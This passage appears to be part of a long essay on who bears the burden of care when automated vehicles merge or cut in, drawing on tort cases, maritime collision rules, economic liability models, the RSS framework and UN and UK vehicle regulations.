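The Austrian exception for disabled people depends on visible signs, but someone can owe extra care before meeting any particular disabled person. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (House of Lords, 1964), workers had dug a trench in a London pavement. Instead of putting up a barrier, they laid a long-handled tool across the path, sloping from near the ground up to about 60 cm. This was enough to protect people who could see it. Haley, who was blind, was walking that way to his bus when his white stick missed the handle. He tripped, and his injuries included deafness.

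CaseMine's *Haley v. London Electricity Board* reports that the judges unanimously rejected the Board's argument that it had to protect only able-bodied pedestrians unless it knew of someone with special needs. They also disagreed with its warning that preparing for every possible infirmity would be unmanageable. Statistics showed that many blind people used the area's pavements, so the Board should have expected one to come past. A light fence about 60 cm high would have been enough, and the Post Office already used such fences.

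The same reasoning applies well to the delivery robot that blocked Emily Ackerman's way off the road. Wheelchair users can be expected at a pavement ramp just as blind people can be expected on a pavement, and the robot could easily have waited elsewhere.

It also matters for disabilities that nobody can see. A single driver might go months without meeting a deaf pedestrian in a risky situation. But if a fleet of automated vehicles passes 100,000 pedestrians a day and one in 500 can't hear a car coming, it passes 200 of them every day, and its operator can hardly call them unforeseeable. *Haley* would not necessarily require the whole fleet to drive at walking pace, because the judges asked only for reasonable precautions and the fence in that case was cheap.

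### Holding course at sea

The international collision rules at sea assign the responder's tasks in more detail. When two motor vessels are on crossing courses and might collide, the one that has the other on its right must keep clear. Briggs and Hamblen (2021), in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, a judgment of the UK Supreme Court, explain what Rule 17 asks of the other vessel, known as the stand-on vessel:

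- At first, its crew must keep their course and speed.
- They may take avoiding action as soon as it becomes apparent that the other vessel isn't keeping clear.
- They must act once they are so close that the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

The crew of the stand-on vessel hold their course so that the other crew can plan a way round them. The other vessel therefore needs a path that is safe if the stand-on vessel carries on as before. This makes the test for reliance a legal duty. A ship that follows a bend in a river is still keeping its course.

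A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1965) complained that an older rule made crews with priority keep their course and speed until danger of collision was imminent, and called this "a rather dubious privilege". The rules adopted in 1972 let them act earlier, but the other crew must still keep clear. That crew may not count on the crew with priority to avoid a collision, even though the crew with priority must eventually try.

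The collision behind the 2021 judgment shows the danger of this mistake. In 2015, the tanker Alexandra 1 was waiting outside the port of Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, as the container ship Ever Smart came out. The tanker's captain misunderstood a radio conversation and thought the other ship would pass behind him, so he didn't turn towards the channel as he normally would have. The collision rules forbid assumptions based on "scanty information". The Ever Smart's crew were keeping a poor lookout. The ships had been closing on a steady bearing, a standard warning of collision, for 23 minutes. The accident cost their owners almost $12 million in total.

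Suppose the driver behind in the merge had to follow Rule 17. The merging car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and can't return to its old lane. For the first 1.75 s, its driver can still prevent the collision alone by accelerating. During this time, the driver behind may brake if the merging driver clearly isn't speeding up. After 1.75 s, the gap is down to 6.25 m and the merging driver can no longer prevent the collision alone, so the driver behind must brake.

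Ships' crews often have many minutes to go through these stages, whereas 1.75 s is barely longer than many people's reaction time. The Highway Code doesn't make drivers wait that long, which would be foolish. But the sea rules suggest a sensible division of responsibility, in which the driver behind has to help but the merging driver has no right to count on it.

### When software does the driving

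None of these cases involved an automated vehicle, and they leave several questions open, including how fast a vehicle has to react before "only seconds" stops being an excuse. Suppose a car enters a junction on green at 54 km/h, and another car turns across its path 25 m ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², a person who reacts in 1.5 s needs 37 m to stop and can't avoid the crash, while software that reacts in 0.3 s needs 19 m and can stop in time.

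A judge could hold an automated vehicle to the standard for human drivers, to a standard based on its own abilities, or to the vehicle approval rules. Judging it by its own abilities would prevent more injuries. It would also give automated vehicles more of the responsibility for avoiding accidents, including when other people break the rules.

Another question is what counts as an understanding between a driver and a machine. When a driver slows down, Liu and colleagues' merging software infers that the driver will probably make room. Under the German rule, the driver might say that they slowed for another reason and never agreed to anything. Flashing the headlights would be better evidence, but The Highway Code tells drivers to do this only to show that they are there.

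Software also leaves better evidence of what the first mover expected. A person who merges can honestly say they thought the other driver would let them in. Li and colleagues' planner estimates the probability that the other driver will yield, and rounds anything above 85 per cent up to certainty. If it merges at 86 per cent and causes a crash, its records could show that it had estimated a one-in-seven chance of the driver not yielding.

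Under the California instruction, lawyers could argue over whether a one-in-seven chance means the operator should have known the driver would not brake. They would have less to argue about under Lord Uthwatt's test, because a mistake that one driver in seven makes is clearly common.

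## Who should pay when the other party could have prevented the accident?

In *Davies v Mann*, an English case of 1842, a man tied his donkey's front feet together and left it on a public road, where a wagon pulled by three horses came along too fast and killed it. The owner had been careless, and careless claimants then usually recovered nothing, but he won because the driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care.

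H2O's *Davies v. Mann*, an entry in an online law casebook, uses the case to introduce the doctrine of last clear chance. Under this doctrine, whoever had the last opportunity to avoid an accident must pay for it, even if the other party was careless first. In this case, the owner who left his donkey in the road was the first mover, and the wagon driver who hit it was the responder. The doctrine gives drivers a reason to avoid things carelessly left in the road, but it may also encourage people to leave things there.

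Courts have disagreed about very similar cases. *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim* (Visscher, 2008) describes a case in which a driver hit a truck that someone had negligently left on a highway. The court held the driver liable for having had the last clear chance to avoid the collision. But when a car hit an unlit combine harvester in the middle of a Lithuanian road, the court blamed only the person who had left it there.

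### The cost of an accident that never happens

*Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (Shavell, 1982) studies how liability affects two parties who act one after the other. Suppose the first mover can spend 10 on care to cut the chance of a dangerous situation from 20 to 10 per cent. If danger arises, the responder can spend 200 to prevent an accident. If the responder doesn't, an accident follows half the time and causes a loss of 1,000. Spending the 200 is therefore worthwhile, because it prevents an average loss of 500.

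| Who takes care | First mover's care | Responder's care | Accident losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Only the responder | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Only the first mover | 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If only the responder takes care, no accident happens and nobody has a loss to sue over, but the responder bears an average cost of 40. Half of that would have arisen even if the first mover had been careful, so the first mover saves 10 by adding 20 to the responder's costs. The 15 m merge works the same way when the driver behind brakes in time.

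### Which liability rule works?

Shavell's main result is that both parties act well under liability rules that give the responder reason to take care if and only if the first mover did. The "only if" gives the first mover a reason to take care, though leaving careless people unprotected sounds perverse. A first mover who expects no protection if careless will spend 10 to avoid an average loss of 100. The responder then takes care too, and the total cost is 30.

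Whether a rule achieves this depends on which party suffers the loss. Under strict liability, the injurer always pays. Under negligence, the injurer pays only after failing to take reasonable care. Either rule can include a contributory negligence defence, which denies compensation to a careless victim. The table gives the total cost under each rule, using the numbers from the example above.

| Rule | Victim moves first | Injurer moves first |
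|---|---|---|
| No liability | 60 | 40 |
| Strict liability | 40 | 60 |
| Strict liability with the defence | 30 | 40 |
| Negligence | 40 | 30 |
| Negligence with the defence | 30 | 40 |

The donkey's owner was a victim who acted first. If the wagon driver could use the contributory negligence defence, he would owe nothing to a careless owner, so owners would have good reason to keep their donkeys off the road. The last clear chance rule removes that defence, which raises the cost from 30 to 40.

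The defence does harm when a merging driver, who moves first, injures the driver behind. It gives the driver behind a reason to brake even for a careless merge, so the merging driver can count on them to brake. Without the defence, a careless merging driver would have to pay for the whole loss. In the model, the driver behind then wouldn't bother to brake, and the merging driver, knowing this, wouldn't cut in.

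Real drivers brake whatever the law says about compensation, because money can't fully make up for a broken neck. The merging driver can therefore still count on them to brake, and the cost is 40 even under the rule that should have brought it down to 30. Liability for accidents does little to deter a first mover if the people at risk nearly always protect themselves.

### When some people overlook the danger

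Shavell also found an extension of the model in which his main result may not hold. The result can fail, for instance, when some people don't notice the danger. Suppose the victim moves first, and 20 per cent of victims overlook the risk and take no care under any rule. With the contributory negligence defence, the other 80 per cent take care, but responders don't protect the careless ones. The average cost is

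0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44.

Without the defence, responders protect everyone, so victims have no reason to take care and the cost is 40. That is now lower than the cost with the defence. With these numbers, the defence raises the cost whenever more than one victim in seven overlooks the risk, so the decision in *Davies v Mann* makes sense if many donkey owners overlook it.

In the best outcome, the 80 per cent of first movers who notice the risk would take care and responders would also protect the other 20 per cent, at a cost of only 32. Visscher describes a rule by the economist Donald Wittman that could achieve this. A careless first mover pays for the responder's extra care, and a responder who fails to take that care pays for the accident. In the example above, carelessness costs the responder an extra 20 on average, so a first mover who had to pay that amount would rather spend 10 on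 care.

Courts can't easily apply this rule, because people rarely sue when no accident happened. Wittman suggested that traffic fines could partly serve the same purpose. Police can fine a speeding driver without waiting for a crash, and the fine could reflect how much trouble speeding causes everyone else. Visscher notes that fines don't help if the first mover's mistake isn't an offence, or if the responder has no time to react.

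### Sharing the loss

Most US states now divide the loss between two careless parties, according to *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019), a draft paper on accident law and automated vehicles. Suppose a merging driver has a $10,000 loss and is 60 per cent at fault. The driver recovers $4,000 in California or New York, but nothing in Texas or Illinois, which deny compensation to claimants who bear more than about half the fault. A few states, including Virginia, still deny compensation to any negligent claimant. Juries can also divide fault between a person and a manufacturer, as one in Florida did in 2025 after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

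Dividing the loss doesn't solve the problem in the example above, though it seems fair. When danger arises, a responder who takes no care causes an average loss of 500. If a court would make the responder pay more than 40 per cent of that, spending 200 on care is cheaper. The responder then protects careless victims, who have no reason to change. If the share is below 40 per cent, the responder lets the accident happen. With 20 per cent of victims overlooking the risk, the cost is 40 if the responder takes care and 44 if not, and no division brings it down to 32. Wittman made the same objection to comparative negligence in general. Visscher still considers it a reasonable second best where Wittman's own rule won't work.

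Visscher explains that under Dutch law, a motorist who hits a cyclist or pedestrian aged 14 or over must usually bear at least half the loss, unless the victim's mistake was too unlikely to expect. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held a tram driver liable for at least half after he rang the bell twice at a cyclist, who didn't respond and then turned left in front of the tram without looking. By contrast, an Italian court left the whole loss with a pedestrian who had crossed on red.

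Dutch motorists who hit a child under 14 almost always pay full damages. Visscher accepts this, because small children can't take much more care than they do, so drivers have to be more careful to compensate. He objects to extending the motorist's liability to accidents with adults who could easily have been careful, because it lets those adults pass the cost of their carelessness to the motorist.

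His argument assumes that damages fully compensate the victim. A cyclist who gets only half of their medical bills paid still has a strong reason to avoid being hit by a tram. This objection is stronger for someone who steps in front of a cautious automated vehicle, because they expect it to stop and so don't expect to need compensation.

### Sparks from the railway

A responder may have to take precautions long before any danger appears. Steam locomotives used to throw sparks that set fire to crops and haystacks. Suppose a railway can prevent these fires by spending 100 a year on spark control, or the farmers beside the line can prevent them by leaving land empty, which costs them 300 a year. If courts denied compensation to anyone who stacked hay near the track, the farmers would leave the land empty. The railway could then stop controlling its sparks, saving 100 while the farmers lost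 300, and the matter would never reach court because there would be no fires.

The legal scholar Mark Grady examined this problem in *Common Law Control of Strategic Behavior* (1988). One party deliberately takes too little care and counts on the other to make up for it with extra care, called compensating care. Grady used the railway cases to study how judges restrained this behaviour.

In *LeRoy Fibre Co. v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway* (1914), sparks from a locomotive burned flax straw that a company had stacked on its own land near the track. A majority of the US Supreme Court held that the company could use its land without guarding against the railway's negligence, much as the trust principle lets drivers assume that others will take reasonable care. Justice Holmes thought the straw's distance from the track could matter, because even a well-run train gives off some sparks.

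Lawyers and economists still disagree about why the railway should pay. Many economists follow Ronald Coase, who pointed out that the fire needs the straw as much as the sparks, so both parties cause it. They would put the burden on whoever can prevent the fire more cheaply. *Jefferson Meets Coase* (Claeys, 2008) argues that landowners' natural rights explain the traditional law better. With the figures above, both views favour the farmers. If spark control cost 500 a year, the economists would have the farmers clear their land, but someone who treated the farmers' rights as decisive would still hold the railway responsible.

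Farmers are free to stack hay, but they should still stamp out a small fire if they can. The railway can't easily exploit this duty to help in an emergency, because it can't count on a farmer being beside the track when a fire starts. A first mover can exploit a duty to rescue more easily when the rescue is more predictable. A merging car's software, for example, can detect a driver behind it and estimate how hard that driver will brake.

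### Do human drivers relax around automated vehicles?

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models how liability affects the care that drivers and a manufacturer take when human-driven and automated vehicles share the road. In the model, a lawmaker first sets the liability rule. The manufacturer then chooses how good its automated vehicles' sensors will be, which sets one level of care for the whole fleet. Finally, human drivers choose how careful to be. They can tell which vehicles are automated and may be more or less careful around them.

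After a crash, party i pays this share of the loss:

(σ_i/c_i) / (σ_i/c_i + σ_j/c_j),

where c is a party's level of care and σ is the standard that the lawmaker sets for it. Suppose an automated vehicle takes twice as much care as a human driver. If both face the same standard, the driver pays two thirds of the loss. If the driver's standard is half as high as the vehicle's, each pays half. However careful they are, both always pay something, whereas an ordinary negligence rule lets a careful injurer off entirely.

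Human drivers relax because their own care achieves less when the other vehicle is careful. In the main example, the chance of a crash is

1/(10c_A + 10c_H + 1),

where c_A is the automated vehicle's care and c_H the driver's. If both are 1, the chance is 4.8 per cent. Raising the vehicle's care to 1.5 lowers it to 3.8 per cent. But a small increase in the driver's care now reduces the chance by about a third less than before, while being just as tiring.

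Di and colleagues first held both sides to the same standard. As the automated share of traffic rose to 70 per cent, the manufacturer bought better sensors and human drivers took less care around its vehicles. Beyond 70 per cent, the manufacturer spent slightly less on sensors and the drivers became slightly more careful again. The overall crash rate still fell as automated vehicles became more common, so the drivers' reduced care cancelled only part of the benefit.

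The opposite happened when the manufacturer cared much more about the cost of sensors. Its vehicles drove less carefully than human drivers, who became more careful but couldn't fully compensate. Crashes became more frequent as the automated share grew from zero to 40 per cent.

The researchers then looked for the rule that minimised the total of crash losses and the cost of care. While fewer than half of vehicles were automated, the best rule was stricter with human drivers. Above half, it was stricter with the manufacturer, and human drivers took even less care than under equal standards. Di and colleagues conclude that good liability rules help to stop drivers from relaxing, but once most vehicles in their example are automated, the best rule lets drivers relax and has the manufacturer compensate by taking more care. This can be sensible, since the model assumes that automated vehicles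 can achieve the same care at lower cost.

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. To relate the model to real crash rates, the researchers compared 69 crashes with 8,295 incidents in a study of human drivers, and 25 Waymo collisions with 9,359 occasions when a person had to intervene. Neither comparison includes ordinary encounters in which nothing went wrong. However, there is some field evidence that people relax, including the experiment in which drivers followed an automated car more closely and accepted smaller gaps around it.

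### Paying for other people's care

In Talley's model, an automated vehicle prevents every accident in situations its software can handle and does nothing to prevent accidents in other situations. The manufacturer can pay to extend the range of situations the software can handle. Ideally, people would take no care in those situations and extra care in the rest.

A vehicle's manufacturer has no reason to improve the software if it never has to pay for accidents, and other people have no reason to be careful if it always does. Talley finds that either a negligence standard for the vehicle's design or strict liability with a contributory negligence defence can avoid both problems. In its summary of the draft, the Hoover Institution notes that some states would still need substantial legal reforms. Talley lists four states, including Pennsylvania, that don't allow the usual defence based on the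 victim's negligence in product liability cases.

Even a manufacturer that expects to pay for every accident ignores what other drivers spend to avoid one. Suppose that each time the software can't cope, another driver must spend 2 on extra care, which still leaves a 1 per cent chance of an accident with a loss of 300. Each failure then costs 5 on average, 2 for care and 3 for accidents. The manufacturer expects to pay only the 3, so it invests too little in the software.

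Talley corrects this by adding the missing cost to the damages. The extra amount is the cost of care divided by the chance of an accident, or 2/0.01 = 200. The manufacturer then pays 500 after each accident, which averages 5 per encounter and covers both the harm and the cost of care. This gives the manufacturer the right incentive, but one injured driver receives the value of the care that about a hundred drivers took, and the other 99 could reasonably object that they get nothing for theirs.

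The correction also requires someone to know how often people prevent these accidents and what it costs them. Talley's basic model assumes that people can tell whether the software will handle the situation. A driver who sees an automated vehicle drifting towards their lane usually can't tell, so they may brake when they don't need to or fail to brake when they do.

Talley thinks it is almost meaningless to ask whether software took reasonable care at the moment of a crash, and would judge its design instead. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) outlines an opposing proposal by the law professor William Widen and a co-author, under which the "computer driver" would owe other people a duty of care, as a human driver does. Product liability would keep its usual role but would no longer be the only remedy for everyday crashes.

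The proposal seems workable because a judge can assess a merge without knowing what the driver was thinking. An injured person could argue that a careful driver would have waited for a larger gap, and wouldn't need an engineer to find the fault in the software. The two approaches would often reach the same result. If a planner treats an 86 per cent chance that the other driver will yield as a certainty, that decision makes both the design poor and the merge careless.

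### One policy for millions of encounters

A fleet operator chooses a policy that every vehicle follows, whereas a person decides on each merge separately and may misjudge one because they are tired. Suppose a fleet makes a million merges a day, and the operator is considering software that accepts smaller gaps. Each merge would save the operator 5 cents but cost the driver behind 8 cents in delay and discomfort. One merge in 10 million would end in a crash, with a loss of $100,000.

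| Effect of the new software | Amount per day |
|---|---|
| Operator's savings | $50,000 |
| Crash losses | $10,000 |
| Burden on drivers behind | $80,000 |

Even if the operator pays for every crash, it still gains $40,000 a day, while the drivers behind lose $80,000. Liability for crashes therefore wouldn't stop the change, however reliably the courts enforced it, and drivers are unlikely to sue over a loss of 8 cents.

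The operator also can't claim ignorance. A person who made 10,000 such merges in a lifetime would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a crash, and might honestly believe that the gaps were safe. The fleet would average one crash every ten days. Long before the first crash, its operator could measure how hard other drivers brake.

Vehicles in a fleet that run the same software may also all make the same mistake. In the earlier example, only 20 per cent of first movers overlooked the risk. If a whole fleet overlooked it and responders had no reason to protect careless vehicles, the average cost would be 100 per encounter, compared with 40 if responders always protected them. Drivers should therefore keep their duty to brake for a badly timed merge, and the law needs another way to discourage the operator from relying on them to brake.

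A charge for the burden, which is Wittman's idea applied to a fleet, would work in this example. If the operator had to pay 8 cents for each merge into a smaller gap, its daily gain of $40,000 would become a loss of $40,000, and it would keep the old software. Regulators may find the charge easier to enforce against a fleet than against individual drivers, because they could use the vehicles' own records of surrounding traffic.

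Regulators would also have to decide what to charge for. If the charge depended on how hard the driver behind actually braked, the operator would pay more when that driver was nervous, and anyone who disliked automated vehicles could raise the operator's bill by braking harder than necessary. A fairer measure is the braking that the merge made necessary, calculated from the gap, the closing speed and a realistic reaction time. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the 15 m merge would count as 1.7 m/s² of braking, however hard the driver behind actually braked.

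## What do safety rules let automated vehicles assume about other people?

Engineers who write safety rules for automated vehicles have to decide which reactions a vehicle may count on from other people, because a vehicle that allowed for every possible mistake by others could never drive. For a merge, they have to decide how fast the driver behind should react. A regulator who wanted to charge for the braking that a merge makes necessary would first have to make the same decision.

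### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They doubted that test driving could prove a car safe enough. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving, and the researchers thought the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the software. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered less than 1 per cent of that distance.

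"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" aims to prove mathematically that a car will never cause an accident. It can't prove that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others can't escape if one of them swerves into it. The proof starts from five common-sense rules: drivers shouldn't hit anyone from behind, shouldn't cut in recklessly, should take right of way only when others give it, should be careful where they can't see far, and must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

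The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max).

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The paper leaves the values to regulators, so those below are only examples for the 15 m merge.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 25 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
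| ρ | Time the rear driver takes to respond | 1 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration by the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Weakest braking by the rear car after that | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula describes a bad case where the front car brakes hard just as the rear driver is speeding up. The rear car travels 26 m before its driver responds and another 91 m while braking. The front car needs 25 m to stop, so the required gap is about 92 m, six times the gap the merging driver left.

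If the merging car were certain to hold 20 m/s, the same rear driver would need only 12 m of that distance. The other 80 m is there in case the merging car has to stop hard right after changing lanes.

RSS treats two cars as in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. What they must do depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a driver catches up with a car in the same lane, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, so the rear driver must brake. In the merge, the cars were already less than 92 m apart but safe in separate lanes. The lane change then made the sideways distance unsafe, so under the rule against reckless cut-ins, the merging car should have stopped moving across. The driver behind must still brake if that would prevent a crash, much as the crew of a stand-on vessel must eventually act.

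### How the numbers decide what a car may count on

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would ban a car from relying on anyone else to adapt. It could change lane only if everyone else could carry on undisturbed. They rejected this rule as "over-cautious" because such a car would block traffic. Instead, they want regulators to set the values in the formula, which would then define what a driver or machine may assume about others.

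| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 92 m |
| Rear driver takes 2.5 s to respond | 156 m |
| Rear driver takes 0.5 s to respond | 72 m |
| Rear driver brakes at 6 m/s² | 62 m |
| Rear driver takes 0.5 s, doesn't speed up and brakes at 8 m/s² | 27 m |

Lenient values let a car drive assertively because it can assume that other people have quick reactions and good brakes. Strict values protect people who react more slowly, but a car that used them might never get into a busy lane. With the first set of values, two cars would have to stay 78 m apart even if both were travelling at 25 m/s. At that speed, the Highway Code's two-second rule requires 50 m, and many drivers leave less.

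*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as requiring vehicles to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively. The paper calls this distinction social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. A regulator who changes the response time from 2.5 s to 0.5 s therefore makes a social choice, even though the response time looks like a technical setting.

### Objections to RSS

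RSS guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that cars following the rules don't collide lengthwise. But if the driver behind takes 2.5 s to respond, a gap of 92 m may not be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and reply that nobody can drive without assumptions about others. Their approach at least makes those assumptions public. Li and colleagues' planner also assumes that some drivers will yield, but a regulator would have to read its code to find the 85 per cent threshold.

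Another objection is that one set of values can't suit everyone. If a lorry is following the rear driver so closely that the driver can brake at no more than 1.5 m/s², the required gap grows to 244 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would allow different values for wet or icy roads, and for robotic and human drivers. A regulator could also require wider margins when a vehicle detects a lorry or a child, but not for a disability that the vehicle can't detect.

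The proof also assumes that the car measures its surroundings correctly. If the merging car underestimates the other car's speed by 2 m/s, it actually needs a gap of 108 m rather than 92 m. The researchers deal with such errors separately, using independent sensing systems that check one another.

RSS addresses only collisions, which is its most important weakness as a limit on shifting burdens onto others. A driver 92 m behind the merging car barely has to slow down. With more lenient values, the same driver might have to brake sharply and often, and every merge would still count as safe under the formula.

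### An agreed list without agreed numbers

In 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions in models that developers use to keep automated vehicles safe. It requires assumptions about other road users, including how fast they may travel, how hard they may brake or accelerate, and how long they may take to respond. The assumptions must cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.

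The standard doesn't set the values. One developer could allow the driver behind 1 s to respond and another could allow 2.5 s, so the RSS formula would require gaps of 92 m and 156 m respectively. A shared list still helps, because a regulator can ask both developers for the same figures and make them defend the difference. The developers might well disagree about whether it is reasonably foreseeable that a driver will be looking at a phone.

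### When someone cuts in front of the machine

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets numbers for systems that drive a car at up to 130 km/h on motorways and similar roads while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over.

One of its tests makes the automated car the responder. Another car cuts in at a lower speed and then holds that speed. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

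v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s,

where v is the closing speed in m/s. This allows the car 0.35 s to respond and then assumes that it brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the limit is 0.77 s, or a gap of 3.8 m. The test applies only if the other car has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 s.

An automated car therefore has to cope with much tighter merges than the one at 15 m. That protects its passengers, but it also gives other drivers good reason to expect that it will brake if they cut in. The regulation may make these cars as easy to exploit on a motorway as Millard-Ball expects them to be in a city.

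*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation includes two computer models of a human driver for deciding which crashes outside such fixed limits an automated car should have prevented. If the modelled driver could have avoided a crash, the automated car should have avoided it too.

In the first model, the driver notices a cut-in when the other car has drifted more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 1.15 s to react, waits until a collision is less than 2 s away, and then brakes at 7.6 m/s². In the 15 m merge, this driver would not brake until the gap had shrunk to 10 m, and would then brake about six times as hard as necessary. In the second model, the driver predicts the other car's path and adjusts braking to the threat.

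In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025), Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. They removed the real driver's braking from each recording and had each model control the car instead.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later | 27 | 10 |
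| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Crashed | 3 | 0 |

The first model typically braked half a second later than the human drivers, and the second 0.7 s earlier. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The human drivers avoided every crash, but this was inevitable because the researchers studied only near-crashes and left out distracted drivers. The first model's three crashes are still worrying, because they would be classed as unpreventable and an automated car could have the same ones and be excused. The second model may be unfairly strict, since it sometimes brakes for small movements that a careful person would ignore.

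### When the machine cuts in

Regulation 157 also limits how much an automated car may make other drivers slow down when it changes lane. The car must aim not to make an approaching driver slow down. If traffic makes that unavoidable, it may not make the driver brake harder than 3 m/s². The calculation assumes the driver starts braking 0.4 s after the car crosses the line if the car has already been moving sideways for a second with the other vehicle in view. Otherwise, it assumes a delay of 1.4 s. The gap between the two vehicles must never be shorter than the distance the automated car travels in one second.

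At the speeds in the merge, the driver behind closes in by 2 m before braking and another 4.2 m while braking at 3 m/s². The one-second margin adds 20 m, so the required gap is about 26 m, or 31 m with the longer delay.

The regulation is more permissive during a minimum risk manoeuvre, when the car automatically tries to reach safety, for instance after a severe failure. The car may then make others brake at up to 3.7 m/s². If it is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder and has signalled for long enough, the margin falls to half a second and the calculation allows no delay.

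| Rule applied to the merge | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Avoid contact if the driver reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 3 m/s² | 11.7 m |
| Regulation 157, most permissive case in a minimum risk manoeuvre | 13.4 m |
| Regulation 157, ordinary lane change | 26 or 31 m |
| RSS with the example values | 92 m |

The 15 m merge is therefore illegal when an automated car makes it to overtake, but can be acceptable when the car has to get off the road. This seems right, because a broken-down car in a fast lane endangers everyone.

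In an ordinary lane change, the 26 m gap demands less of the driver behind than the assumed reaction time of 0.4 s suggests. If the automated car keeps its speed, that driver could look away for more than 4 s and still avoid contact by braking at 3 m/s², mostly because of the one-second margin. The margin would help much less if the automated car braked hard after merging, which is the case RSS adds 80 m to cover.

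The limit of 3 m/s² protects other drivers from discomfort as well as from crashes. It applies only where a country has no more specific traffic rule, so Austria's ban on making drivers with priority brake abruptly could be stricter.

The regulation also requires the car to allow for speeding. If the car detects nobody behind, it must still assume that a vehicle is just beyond the range of its sensors, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On speed, this is stricter than the rule courts generally apply to drivers, who may assume that others will obey the law.

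### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for safer roads overall and for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver.

In June, the government published ten draft principles in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A parliamentary letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full set of rules.

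None of the draft principles limits how hard a vehicle may make others brake. Under the closest ones, vehicles should behave predictably and be considerate around people at greater risk, such as children, older adults and disabled people. Vehicles also shouldn't disproportionately increase the risk to any group, which could matter if merging software relied mainly on cautious drivers to make room.

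The first principle may have more effect, because it requires vehicles to follow the Highway Code. Taken literally, the Code's advice not to force others to change course or speed is stricter than Regulation 157. But human drivers constantly go against this advice in heavy traffic, and an assessor could reasonably think that a careful and competent driver sometimes has to.

The draft also requires developers who use data from human drivers to choose drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. These drivers are good models for how the vehicle itself should drive, but a developer who used the same data to predict whether other drivers will brake would leave out those most likely to hit someone.

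### The new UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts is a technical regulation that countries such as the United States can choose to write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

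Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The new rules are much less specific than Regulation 157. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft technical regulation as requiring that a vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision", but notes that it sets no numerical performance limits. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor their vehicles on the road and report safety problems.

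A rule against automated vehicles causing collisions doesn't settle who causes a collision when the vehicle merges tightly in front of another driver. If that driver brakes in time, there is no collision and the manufacturer has met the requirement. If the driver brakes too late, the manufacturer can blame the late braking.

The draft regulation also forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, which is more relevant to whether vehicles may count on others to adapt. In April 2026, the UK proposed guidance on what this means, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Vehicles could still use slip roads, slow down for traffic lights and wait to turn, even though others have to adjust their speed. This is sensible, because a ban on affecting anyone would bring back the frozen robot problem. But the proposal doesn't give a figure for how much adjustment is normal.

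Manufacturers also have a lot of freedom to decide what a competent and careful driver would do. Another draft of the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, lets them use a modelled driver, a set of behaviours or a combination, if they explain their choice. One company could therefore count on drivers to brake at 3 m/s² and another could count on 2 m/s², and both might be approved.

### Counting on the person inside

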